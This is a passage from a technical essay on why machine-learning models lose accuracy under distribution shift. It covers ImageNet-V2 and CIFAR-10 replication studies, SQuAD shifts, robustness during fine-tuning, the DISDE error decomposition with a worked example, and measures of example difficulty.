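| ImageNet-V2 (matched to the old set) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues had checked all three test sets by hand for wrong labels, yet the models' average accuracy varied by 14 points across them. That is about the gap between the best and worst neural networks published in the years after AlexNet. They therefore proposed that the models had trouble with slightly harder pictures.

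The problem with this explanation is that ImageNet-V2 should have been very slightly easier than the old test set, because its average selection frequency was higher (0.73 versus 0.71).

### Noise in the selection frequencies

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a mistake in the matching. A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Ten workers give only a rough estimate, so a picture with a true frequency of 0.6 will quite often get seven votes out of ten.

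Errors like this don't cancel out, because the old and new pictures came from dissimilar pools. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out pictures that few people recognised, while the Flickr pool still contained many. A Flickr picture with seven votes is therefore more likely to have got them by luck than an ImageNet picture with the same number.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. We flip each coin ten times and keep the fair ones that land heads every time. These look identical to the rigged coins, but if we flip them again, only about half will land heads.

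They also give a toy model of the bias. It assumes that the true selection frequencies follow two beta distributions, which are simple curves between 0 and 1:

ImageNet pictures: Beta(α + 1, β)

Flickr pool: Beta(α, β)

With α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 0.6 for ImageNet and 0.5 for the Flickr pool. If seven of ten workers selected a picture, its expected true frequency, given the votes and its source, is (3 + 7) / (5 + 10) = 0.67 for ImageNet and (2 + 7) / (4 + 10) = 0.64 for Flickr. The matching procedure treats the two as equal.

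If n workers see each picture, the matched set as a whole ends up as a mixture:

matched set = n / (n + α + β) × (ImageNet distribution) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × (Flickr distribution)

With ten workers, 10/14 of the matched set (about 71%) follows the ImageNet distribution and 4/14 (about 29%) follows the unfiltered pool, so the set's average true frequency is 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.57. The measured average would still be 0.60, because the procedure selects pictures to make the measurements match. Detecting the difference would require new workers. With 40 workers per picture, the pool's share would fall to 9% and the true average would be 0.59.

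Engstrom and colleagues showed each real picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the new pictures were harder for people after all. Both figures are well above those from 2019, probably because the researchers hired only workers with good records this time.

The bias also appears in the 2019 data, which suggests that this change in the workers did not produce the gap. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' votes per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the problem.

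The last step was to estimate how accurate the models would be on ImageNet-V2 if its true selection frequencies had the same distribution as the old set's. This estimate also suffers from noise, so the researchers made it in three ways:

| Correction | Drop that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the pictures using 40 workers' votes | 5.7 points |
| The same, with an estimate of the leftover bias removed | 4.6 points |
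| Fit curves to the true frequencies and to accuracy at each frequency | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

To estimate the leftover bias, they left out one worker at a time and measured how much the answer changed. The last method is meant to avoid the bias altogether. By that estimate, lower selection frequencies account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 69%.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, from some other difference between the pictures, or from further bias. For example, two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the old pictures, but only the second group had approved the new ones.

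The correction also weakens the case against overfitting a little. The slope of the line falls from 1.13 (± 0.05) to 1.01 (± 0.09), so better models no longer gain more on the new pictures than on the old ones. Overfitting would make them gain less on the new pictures, and the corrected slope doesn't clearly show that either.

### Evidence from CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10.1 has no selection frequencies, so researchers had to look for other evidence. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell the old pictures from the new ones, and the best of them was right 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They also added about half of the new pictures to the training data, which raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. If the new pictures were very different from the old ones, we would expect a higher score in the first experiment and a larger gain in the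 second. But neither test is strong, because the networks in the first had only 3,200 pictures to learn from and the second added only about 1,000 pictures to 50,000.

Lu, Nott and colleagues (2020) took up the question in a workshop paper, *Harder or Different?*, for which they collected a third set of images, CIFAR-10.2. According to *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021), some of the drop on CIFAR-10.1 comes from harder examples.

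CIFAR-10.2 is large enough to train on, which makes a cleaner comparison possible. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), it has 12,000 pictures from Tiny Images, with 10,000 suggested for training, and the annotators who chose them were not the ones who worked on CIFAR-10.1. One could train one model on CIFAR-10 pictures and another on the same number from CIFAR-10.2, then test both models on both kinds. Each model should do better on its own kind if the new pictures are only different, but both should do worse on the new pictures if those are harder.

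*Deephys* (2023) compared the features that a classifier's neurons respond to in CIFAR-10 and the newer CIFAR-10.2. The neurons responded to almost the same features in both sets, although accuracy was about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2. The new set did contain many difficult pictures and many with wrong labels.

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measured difficulty directly with a confusion score, which needs no labels. They trained several copies of a network on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. After each pass through the training data (an epoch), they averaged the probabilities that the M copies gave to each class j for a picture x, and calculated the entropy of the result, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

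p_t(x) = average over the M networks of their class probabilities at epoch t

s_t(x) = − Σ_j p_t^j(x) log p_t^j(x)

The confusion score s(x) is the average of s_t(x) over all epochs. It is 0 if every copy assigns probability 1 to the same class in every epoch, and about 2.3 if the probabilities are always equal across the ten classes. Averaging over epochs smooths out fluctuations and gives lower scores to pictures that the networks learn to classify early.

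| Test set | Mean confusion score |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 |

To get a feel for the numbers, consider a picture for which only two classes are in question. A score of 0.357 then corresponds to probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and a score of 0.550 to about 76% and 24%. (CINIC-10 isn't a faithful rebuild, since it includes pictures from ImageNet, and it also has the most wrong labels.)

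The networks made mistakes on pictures with low confusion scores about as often in the new sets as in the old one. Most of the drop came from pictures with high scores, which were more common in the new sets and which the networks often got wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy pictures right and 50% of hard ones. If the share of hard pictures rises from 20% in the old set to 45% in a new one, the model's accuracy falls from 82% to 72%, even though it is just as good at each kind of picture.

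Şimşek and colleagues used this idea to predict accuracy on the new sets. They divided the pictures into 40 groups by confusion score, measured accuracy on the old pictures in each group, and weighted each group by its share of each new set. The predictions were best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10. The method can't predict errors caused by wrong labels or misleading clues, such as a sea background that makes a plane look like a ship, because the networks can all give the same wrong answer, which results in a low confusion score.

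### Whether "harder" is separate from "different"

The confusion score depends on the training data, so it can't show that a picture is hard in itself. Many high-scoring pictures are in black and white or have unusual backgrounds. If the training data had included more pictures like these, the networks would probably have learned to classify them, and the scores would have been lower. A picture with a high score may just have few counterparts in the training data, and a test set with more such pictures has undergone an input shift.

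Accuracy figures don't separate the two explanations either. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which difficulty alone produces the regular pattern of drops. Each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

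accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Suppose the new pictures are hard enough to lower the expression inside the outer brackets by 0.35. ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old pictures, should then score 66.7% on the new ones, and it actually scored 67.0%. AlexNet should drop from 56.5% to 42.6%, and it actually dropped to 44.0%. A single number therefore reproduces most of the pattern.

But the formula contains only the difference s − μ. Making the pictures harder therefore has the same effect as making every classifier less skilled by the same amount, which could happen if the pictures were unfamiliar to all of them. A good fit supports both explanations equally.

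Human performance is a better guide, since people haven't learned from the same training set. On ImageNet, people did find the new pictures harder. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues gave nine graduate students roughly the 5% of pictures from each set that the models found hardest. On average the students were 0.8 points better on the new ones, so these pictures seem to be hard for the models in particular. (This was a small experiment, with only 115 new pictures.)

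Selection frequency is related to how familiar a picture is to the model. ImageNet's creators kept pictures that most workers selected, so pictures with a low selection frequency are rare in the training data. I would still attribute most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to difficulty, because people also had more trouble with its pictures. But the new pictures are also an input shift, and training on more pictures like them might reduce the drop.

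### New questions for language models

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did a similar study with language that included fine-tuned models such as BERT and XLNet. They rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, in which a model picks out the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. They then followed the same procedure with *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and an accepted one on a scale from 0 to 100.

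The study covered more than 100 models, and also had some of the researchers answer about 1,000 questions from each set:

| | Old Wikipedia questions | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF (an older model) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

Results on the new Wikipedia questions show no sign of overfitting. Each point gained on the old questions corresponded to 0.92 points on the new ones, and this rate didn't fall for the best models. XLNet and people both scored 2.7 points lower on the new questions, so these may be slightly harder.

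XLNet scored 10.6 points lower on the Amazon questions than on the new Wikipedia questions, while people scored only 0.3 points lower. This is good evidence that the models had trouble with the unfamiliar text, since the questions weren't much harder for people and the workers, instructions and processing were the same. Across all the models, the average drop from the old test set was 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon.

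Miller and colleagues also tested whether harder questions explained these drops. They sorted the questions by type of answer, by how much the grammar of the question differed from that of the passage, and by the kind of reasoning needed. They then calculated what the scores would have been if only the mix of questions had changed. Changes in answer type and grammar each explained a small fraction of the drops, and changes in the reasoning needed explained almost none.

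Training on more varied data did not consistently make models more robust. Some models were trained on five other question-answering datasets as well as SQuAD. The best of these beat every SQuAD-only model on the Reddit and Amazon test sets, but many of the others were no more robust than the SQuAD-only models.

These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better on all the questions. The method is still useful because comparing models with people on both test sets helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of harder questions.

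### What happens during fine-tuning

An image classifier's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the new pictures is above the accuracy predicted by the straight line. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured their effective robustness after every epoch. It rose at first and then fell, and by the end of fine-tuning it had almost disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. Some of it remained on two test sets with larger shifts, ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) and ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions). Models trained from scratch never had much effective robustness.

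A model can lose effective robustness while getting better on the new pictures. The fitted line (slightly curved in this study) predicts 62.8% on ImageNet-V2 for a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, and 75.2% for one that scores 85%. Suppose a model scores 75% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNet-V2 halfway through fine-tuning, then 85% and 75.2% at the end. Its effective robustness has fallen from 3.2 points to zero, but its accuracy on the new pictures has risen by 9.2 points. Andreassen and colleagues found that accuracy on both test sets kept rising in this way.

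More recent models still end up near the line. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, give results for several versions of the same network, which we can compare with the 2021 prediction:

| Data used before fine-tuning on ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 66.4% | 67.8% |
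| A larger version of ImageNet | 81.8% | 71.4% | 71.0% |
| 400 million images (OpenAI) | 85.3% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| 2 billion images (LAION-2B) | 85.5% | 75.6% | 75.9% |

Pretraining on two billion images made the network more accurate overall, but its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was about what we would expect from any model with the same ImageNet score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise found that pretraining gives little effective robustness on that test set.

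Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned these networks a second time, on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, and tested them on the other seven. When the second fine-tuning dataset was small, the networks pretrained on the most data lost the most accuracy and ended up less accurate than networks pretrained on less.

Remembering the pretraining task isn't enough for a model to keep its effective robustness during fine-tuning. To test whether forgetting explains the loss, Andreassen and colleagues mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 then kept an ImageNet accuracy of 63%, against 39% without the extra images, but its effective robustness was no better.

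A picture's difficulty also depends on how the model was trained. None of the standard models correctly classified 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures, but a pretrained model, stopped when its effective robustness was highest, got 10% of these right. Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern in the 237 pictures it classified correctly. They suggest that its larger and more varied pretraining data had included examples unlike those in ImageNet.

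In language models, out-of-distribution accuracy itself can fall during fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues found that it peaked early and then declined in two tasks besides the card game, one on navigation and one on matrix calculations. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) also reports an early peak, for example a fifth of the way through fine-tuning, followed by a decline while in-distribution accuracy rose.

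Image classifiers don't seem to have this problem to the same extent. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that on DomainNet, a dataset that includes photographs and clip art, accuracy on unfamiliar images fell only slightly after training converged. Accuracy on familiar images also fell, which looks like ordinary overfitting. Full fine-tuning had the highest peak accuracy on unfamiliar images (73%) and linear probing the lowest (61%), the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues found in 2022.

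So stopping early has different effects in the two cases. In the language experiments, it would have made the model better on unfamiliar problems and worse on familiar ones. For the image classifiers that Andreassen and colleagues studied, stopping at the peak of effective robustness would have meant lower accuracy on both the old and the new pictures.

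## Splitting an accuracy drop by reweighting the data

Engstrom and colleagues estimated how much of the ImageNet-V2 drop came from harder pictures by reweighting the pictures according to how easily people recognised them. Cai and colleagues use a more general kind of reweighting that needs no human ratings. Their method, DISDE (from "distribution shift decomposition"), splits a rise in a model's error rate into three parts:

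- The new data contain more of the familiar inputs that the model finds hard.
- The same inputs now have different labels, or different odds of each label.
- The new data contain inputs that were rare or absent in the training data.

These problems have different remedies. A company whose review classifier has the first problem can retrain it with more weight on the hard kinds of review already in its data. For the second, the company needs newly labelled reviews or an extra piece of information, such as the product category. For the third, it has to collect reviews of the unfamiliar kinds.

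The calculation requires only the inputs, the labels and whether each answer was right, so it works the same way for fine-tuned models as for any others.

### How the method works

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of the new data. The conditional risk is the model's expected error on one particular input x:

R_P(x) = expected error on x if its label comes from P

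R_Q(x) = expected error on x if its label comes from Q

The model gives the same answer to x in both cases, so the two risks can differ only if the labels do.

The obvious way to split the rise in error would be to switch to the new inputs first, keeping the old labels, and then switch to the new labels. But some new inputs may never occur under P, and then there is no R_P(x) to use. DISDE therefore compares the labels on a third distribution, the shared distribution S, which covers only inputs that occur in both datasets:

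s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p, q and s are the densities of the inputs under P, Q and S. An input is common under S only if it is fairly common under both P and Q. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

1. More hard familiar inputs: (average of R_P over S) − (average of R_P over P)
2. Changed labels: (average of R_Q over S) − (average of R_P over S)
3. Unfamiliar inputs: (average of R_Q over Q) − (average of R_Q over S)

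The intermediate averages cancel, so the three differences always add up to the total rise. Only the inputs change in the first and third, and only the labels change in the second.

Nobody can collect examples from S, because it is a mathematical construction. Cai and colleagues approximate it by reweighting the examples they have:

1. Measure the model's error on held-out examples from P and on labelled examples from Q.
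2. Pool the two sets and train a second model, the domain classifier, to tell which set an input came from. Its output π(x) is the probability that x came from Q.
3. Weight each P example by π(x) and each Q example by 1 − π(x), and work out the two average errors again.
4. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three parts.

An example therefore counts for more if it could easily have come from the other dataset. These weights are right if the two datasets are the same size. Otherwise, both weights must be divided by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the share of the pooled examples that came from Q. The domain classifier has to score examples it didn't train on, so Cai and colleagues split the data into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others.

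### A worked example

Suppose there are three kinds of input. Kind A is easy, kind B is hard, and kind C doesn't occur in the training data. The error rates in the "training" column come from held-out examples, not the ones the model learned from.

| Kind | Share in training | Share in deployment | Error rate in training | Error rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
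| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | None | 0.50 |

The overall error rate rises by 0.184:

Training: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.120

Deployment: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.304

For the shared distribution, pq/(p + q) is 0.267 for A, 0.133 for B and 0 for C. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives 2/3 A and 1/3 B.

The domain classifier gives the same answer. If the two sets are the same size, an input of kind A has a 1/3 chance of coming from deployment, and one of kind B has a 2/3 chance. Weighted by these chances, the 800 examples of kind A among 1,000 held-out training examples count as 267 and the 200 of kind B count as 133, which is again two to one.

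On the shared distribution, the error rate is 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.167 with the old labels and 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.46 = 0.187 with the new ones. The rise therefore splits as follows:

| Part | Calculation | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| More hard familiar inputs | 0.167 − 0.120 | 0.047 |
| Changed labels | 0.187 − 0.167 | 0.020 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 0.304 − 0.187 | 0.117 |

Kind C accounts for only part of the last row. Without C, A and B would be equally common in the deployment data, and the error rate would be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.255. So C adds 0.304 − 0.255 = 0.049. The other 0.068 comes from kind B, which made up a fifth of the training data.

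This happens because the shared distribution lies between the training and deployment distributions. Among inputs of kinds A and B, the share of B rises from 1/5 in training to 1/3 in the shared distribution and 1/2 in deployment. The first increase counts as "more hard familiar inputs" and the second as "unfamiliar inputs". The calculation also uses a different error rate for B in each case, 0.40 for the first increase and 0.46 for the second. Cai and colleagues accept that the boundary between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary and suggest treating them as similar in practice.

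The shared distribution can also be defined in other ways. One is to make s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which happens to give the same mixture in this example. Cai and colleagues found that their main conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice.

### Tests on census data

Cai and colleagues first tested DISDE on shifts they had built themselves, so they knew the right diagnosis. The task was to predict from census data whether a person has a job. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and involve no pretraining or fine-tuning.

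Accuracy fell from 70% to 61% in the move from West Virginia to Maryland. The researchers had withheld each person's level of education from the model. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so two people with the same inputs have different chances of having a job in the two states, which is a label-relation shift.

In two other tests, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, or too many of them, and the new data covered the general population. These are input shifts. The middle columns show how many percentage points of error DISDE attributed to each part:

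| Training data | More hard familiar inputs | Changed labels | Unfamiliar inputs | Remedy, and accuracy on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education: 61% to 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Add people of all ages: 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data: 69% to 80% |

The diagnoses were correct in all three cases, and the matching remedies worked. In Maryland, a larger share of people who were already hard to predict accounted for only 0.8 points of the drop, with a standard error of about 0.7, so the effect may have been zero.

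The last row shows the effect of the arbitrary boundary in real data. The training set included people of every age, but most of the drop was still assigned to the "unfamiliar" column. Someone who took that column literally might have paid for a new survey, even though reweighting the existing data raised accuracy by 11 points.

### Why one remedy for shift failed

DISDE can also use features instead of the raw inputs. Cai and colleagues did this for networks that classify land use in satellite images. The training images were from before 2013, while the new images were from 2016 or later and had a different mix of regions.

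They compared ordinary training with DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a technique meant to make models robust to such shifts. DANN trains on labelled old images and unlabelled new ones, and learns features that predict the labels of the old images but don't reveal whether an image is old or new. It should therefore reduce the accuracy lost to unfamiliar inputs, but it was no more accurate on the new images than ordinary training.

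The researchers used each network's last layer of features to split its drop in accuracy:

| Part | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| More hard familiar features | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Changed relation between features and labels | 0.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Unfamiliar features | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |

DANN cut the two input parts of the accuracy drop from 7.4 points to 1.7, as its designers intended. But the same features now corresponded to different labels in the old and new images, which added almost as much to the drop as DANN had removed.

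This can happen when the classes become more or less common. Suppose 30% of the old images and 50% of the new ones show farmland. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both sets, the same features must, on average, correspond to farmland more often in the new set. Making the features match has therefore changed their relation to the labels.

The networks came from the public leaderboard of WILDS, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift. Cai and colleagues don't say whether the networks were pretrained, so it's unclear whether this is a result about fine-tuning.

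### Which kind of shift dominates in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers five datasets in table form, such as census records and traffic accidents, with shifts between places and years. For each shift they split the drop of their best XGBoost model (another method that combines decision trees). They highlight seven shifts chosen to cover a wide range:

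| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to label-relation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Whether a person moved house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Length of taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Severity of accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
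| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income, younger to older people (an artificial shift) | 11.2 points | 0% |

Label-relation shift was the main cause in most cases. It accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the 169 pairs of places or years with a drop of more than 8 points (80% in the paper's introduction). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and reaches the same conclusion.

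The likely reason is that tables leave out a lot of relevant information. In the Puerto Rico example, the labels changed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that language mattered, since most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added a column for English proficiency from the census database, the accuracy drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column brought no significant improvement for the shift from California to South Dakota.

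Label-relation shift also weakens the straight-line relationship between old and new accuracy that Recht and colleagues found for images. Liu and colleagues tested 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. A straight line explained 84% of the variation in new accuracy for the artificial shift in age, but only 19% for Puerto Rico and 4% for the accidents. Effective robustness depends on such a line, so it would mean little in the last two cases.

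None of the 22 algorithms fine-tunes a pretrained model, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuned models. Liu and colleagues expect strong label-relation shift to be rarer for images and text, unless the labels are very noisy, because a photograph or a sentence usually contains most of the information needed to label it.

### Finding the variables and people responsible

A small average drop in accuracy can hide a large drop for some of the data. If accuracy falls from 85% to 83% when a hospital adopts another hospital's model, it may have fallen by 20 points for a tenth of the patients and not at all for the rest. Even if the hospital knows that the cause is, say, input shift, it still doesn't know which inputs to look at. Two later methods add a second step that provides this detail.

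Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, divide the responsibility for each kind of shift among the variables. They first work out how the error would have changed in each group of similar people if only a certain set of variables had shifted. They then compare this with the actual change:

value of a set = 1 − (average squared gap between the two changes) / (average squared actual change)

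A set that reproduces the actual changes perfectly has a value of 1. A variable's importance is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the value of a set, over all the sets it could join.

Feng and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on patients in general and 53% on patients with heart failure, and most of the drop came from input shift. Nearly every variable differed between the two groups, so simply comparing averages was little help. Their method picked out two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental illness and substance use in remission. The hospital's clinicians could explain this, because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

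*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that first tests whether the error rose by more than a chosen amount in any subgroup of people above a chosen size. If so, it tests which variables could explain the rise.

One of their models predicted readmissions and was moved from a university hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 41.8% of the second hospital's patients. The leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this difference, input shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. The extraction problem would have been hard to guess from an overall split into input shift and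 label-relation shift.

Both teams also studied the move from Nebraska to Louisiana in predicting public health insurance, so their explanations can be compared. Feng and colleagues found a drop from 84% to 66%, mainly due to label-relation shift, with annual income as the most important variable. Singh and colleagues found a drop of 13.7 points, with both kinds of shift affecting some subgroups, and their best explanation was a group of demographic variables that doesn't include income. The two analyses used different models and samples. Feng and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex and race from the start, so their method could not have picked these variables over income. I would therefore treat the variables that such methods pick out as suggestions to check.

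Singh and colleagues did check theirs, by updating the model only for the affected subgroup and only with the demographic variables. The AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, rose from 69.2 to 74.8, compared with 73.0 when they retrained the model for everyone. Retraining for everyone also made the model worse for another subgroup, where it scored 41.8, compared with 66.4 after the targeted update. But the margins of error are wide and overlap in both comparisons.

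Both methods average the old error rates over the new inputs rather than over a shared distribution. This works only if every kind of new input also occurs in the old data. In the worked example, neither method would have an old error rate to use for kind C.

### Fine-tuned language models

Few papers seem to use these methods on fine-tuned language models. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses DISDE on a pretrained model, but that model works on tables. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the three-part split to consumer panels simulated by language models, but it splits a difference in responses, not in error rates.

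In the closest example, a small test, Singh and colleagues used a version of DistilBERT (a compact relative of BERT) fine-tuned to recognise toxic comments on online articles. They compared its accuracy on comments that mention women with its accuracy on the rest. Their analysis took as input the 768 numbers that DistilBERT uses to represent each comment.

Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the comments that mention women. But SHIFT found a subgroup containing at least 5% of the comments in which input shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. It found no evidence of such a subgroup for label-relation shift (p = 0.83), though this doesn't rule one out.

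The second step of SHIFT requires variables that people can interpret. People can't interpret the 768 numbers, so the researchers read through the affected comments with help from GPT-4o. These comments tended to discuss politics, race and identity more. This may explain the drop, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the training data.

These methods call an input "unfamiliar" if it is unlike the fine-tuning data, though the model may have seen plenty of similar inputs during pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining helps mainly with inputs that could not have appeared in the fine-tuning data. If so, pretraining should shrink the "unfamiliar inputs" part of a drop and leave the other two parts about the same, although the boundary between the two input parts is blurred. Running DISDE on the same network with and without pretraining would be a simple test.

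### Choosing features for text and images

The split depends on which features the domain classifier uses. In the Maryland example, leaving out education turned a difference between the states' populations into a label-relation shift. The satellite networks used the same images and labels, but ordinary training produced an input shift and DANN produced mostly a label-relation shift. Two fine-tuned models can therefore give different splits for the same data, because they may represent it with different features.

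Text and images make the choice harder. Suppose the review company gives its domain classifier the full text of each review. The new reviews name new products, so the classifier can distinguish almost all of them from the old ones. Nearly every example then gets a weight close to zero, and the estimates depend on the few reviews that could belong to either set. If the two sets don't overlap at all, DISDE doesn't apply.

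Broader features, such as the few hundred numbers a language model uses to summarise a review, create more overlap. But anything they leave out, such as the type of product, can show up as label-relation shift.

### Labels, and the errors present before the shift

DISDE also needs labels for the new data, because R_Q(x) is an error rate. Cai and colleagues consider cases where there are enough labels to test a model but too few to train a new one. Finding subgroups takes more labels, and Singh and colleagues recommend subgroups of at least 100 examples.

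If the new labels contain mistakes, the calculation treats them as part of the shift. In the worked example, the error rate on kind B rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The split would be the same whether careless annotators or a real change in the right answers caused this rise.

The method also doesn't explain errors the model was already making, which account for 0.120 of the final 0.304 in the worked example. DISDE takes the 40% error rate on kind B as given, whether B is hard because its inputs are ambiguous or because half of its training labels were wrong.

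## Measures of example difficulty and what they can explain

The natural explanation for the 40% error rate on kind B is that its inputs are hard. This explains nothing unless researchers can measure how hard an example is, preferably in a way that shows whether it is mislabelled, ambiguous or just rare.

The confusion score from the CIFAR-10 studies is one such measure. Four others use, respectively, a network's layers, its progress during training, its output probabilities after training, and the predictions of thousands of separate models.

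### Prediction depth

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers to represent it. Baldock and colleagues measure how early in this series the network's answer becomes fixed:

1. Record the numbers for every training example at the input and after each layer.
2. For the example in question, find the 30 training examples with the most similar numbers at each stage, and take a majority vote of their labels.
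3. The prediction depth is the first layer from which the vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it to the end.

Suppose the final answer is "cat" and the votes are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat. Counting the input as layer 0, the prediction depth is 3.

Answers with a low prediction depth were more likely to be correct on all four image datasets in the study. They were also more stable. The researchers trained 25 copies of a network, measured depth in one copy, and checked how far the other 24 agreed with each other. They agreed more on images with a low depth in the first copy. (These were all image classifiers. Baldock and colleagues expect the same results in other tasks but didn't test any.)

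To separate kinds of difficulty, they measured each image's depth twice, once when it was in the training set and once when it was held out:

| Depth when held out | Depth when in training | What such images are like |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Typical of their class |
| Low | High | Mislabelled, or easily mistaken for another class |
| High | Low | Resemble two classes until the label is known |
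| High | High | Corrupted, or from a rare sub-class |

This only partly separates the causes. Wrong labels and misleading pictures both fall in the second row, and blurred photographs and rare birds both fall in the fourth, so someone still has to look at the images to tell them apart.

Of the 100 images that best fitted the description in the third row, the full network classified only 25% correctly, while the vote after layer 4 classified 98% correctly. The early layers therefore contained enough information to classify most of these images correctly, but the later layers led to wrong answers. Picking out these images required their labels, so the vote isn't a ready-made fix for new inputs.

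### Dataset cartography

*Dataset Cartography* (2020), by Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues, uses information that ordinary fine-tuning already produces. After each epoch e, it records p_e, the probability that the model gives to an example's label. It then calculates two numbers:

confidence = average of p_e over the epochs

variability = standard deviation of p_e over the epochs

Plotting one against the other gives a map with three regions. Here is an invented example of each, with four epochs:

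| Region | p_e after each epoch | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

"Ambiguous" here means that the model's probabilities fluctuate. Annotators may agree perfectly about such an example.

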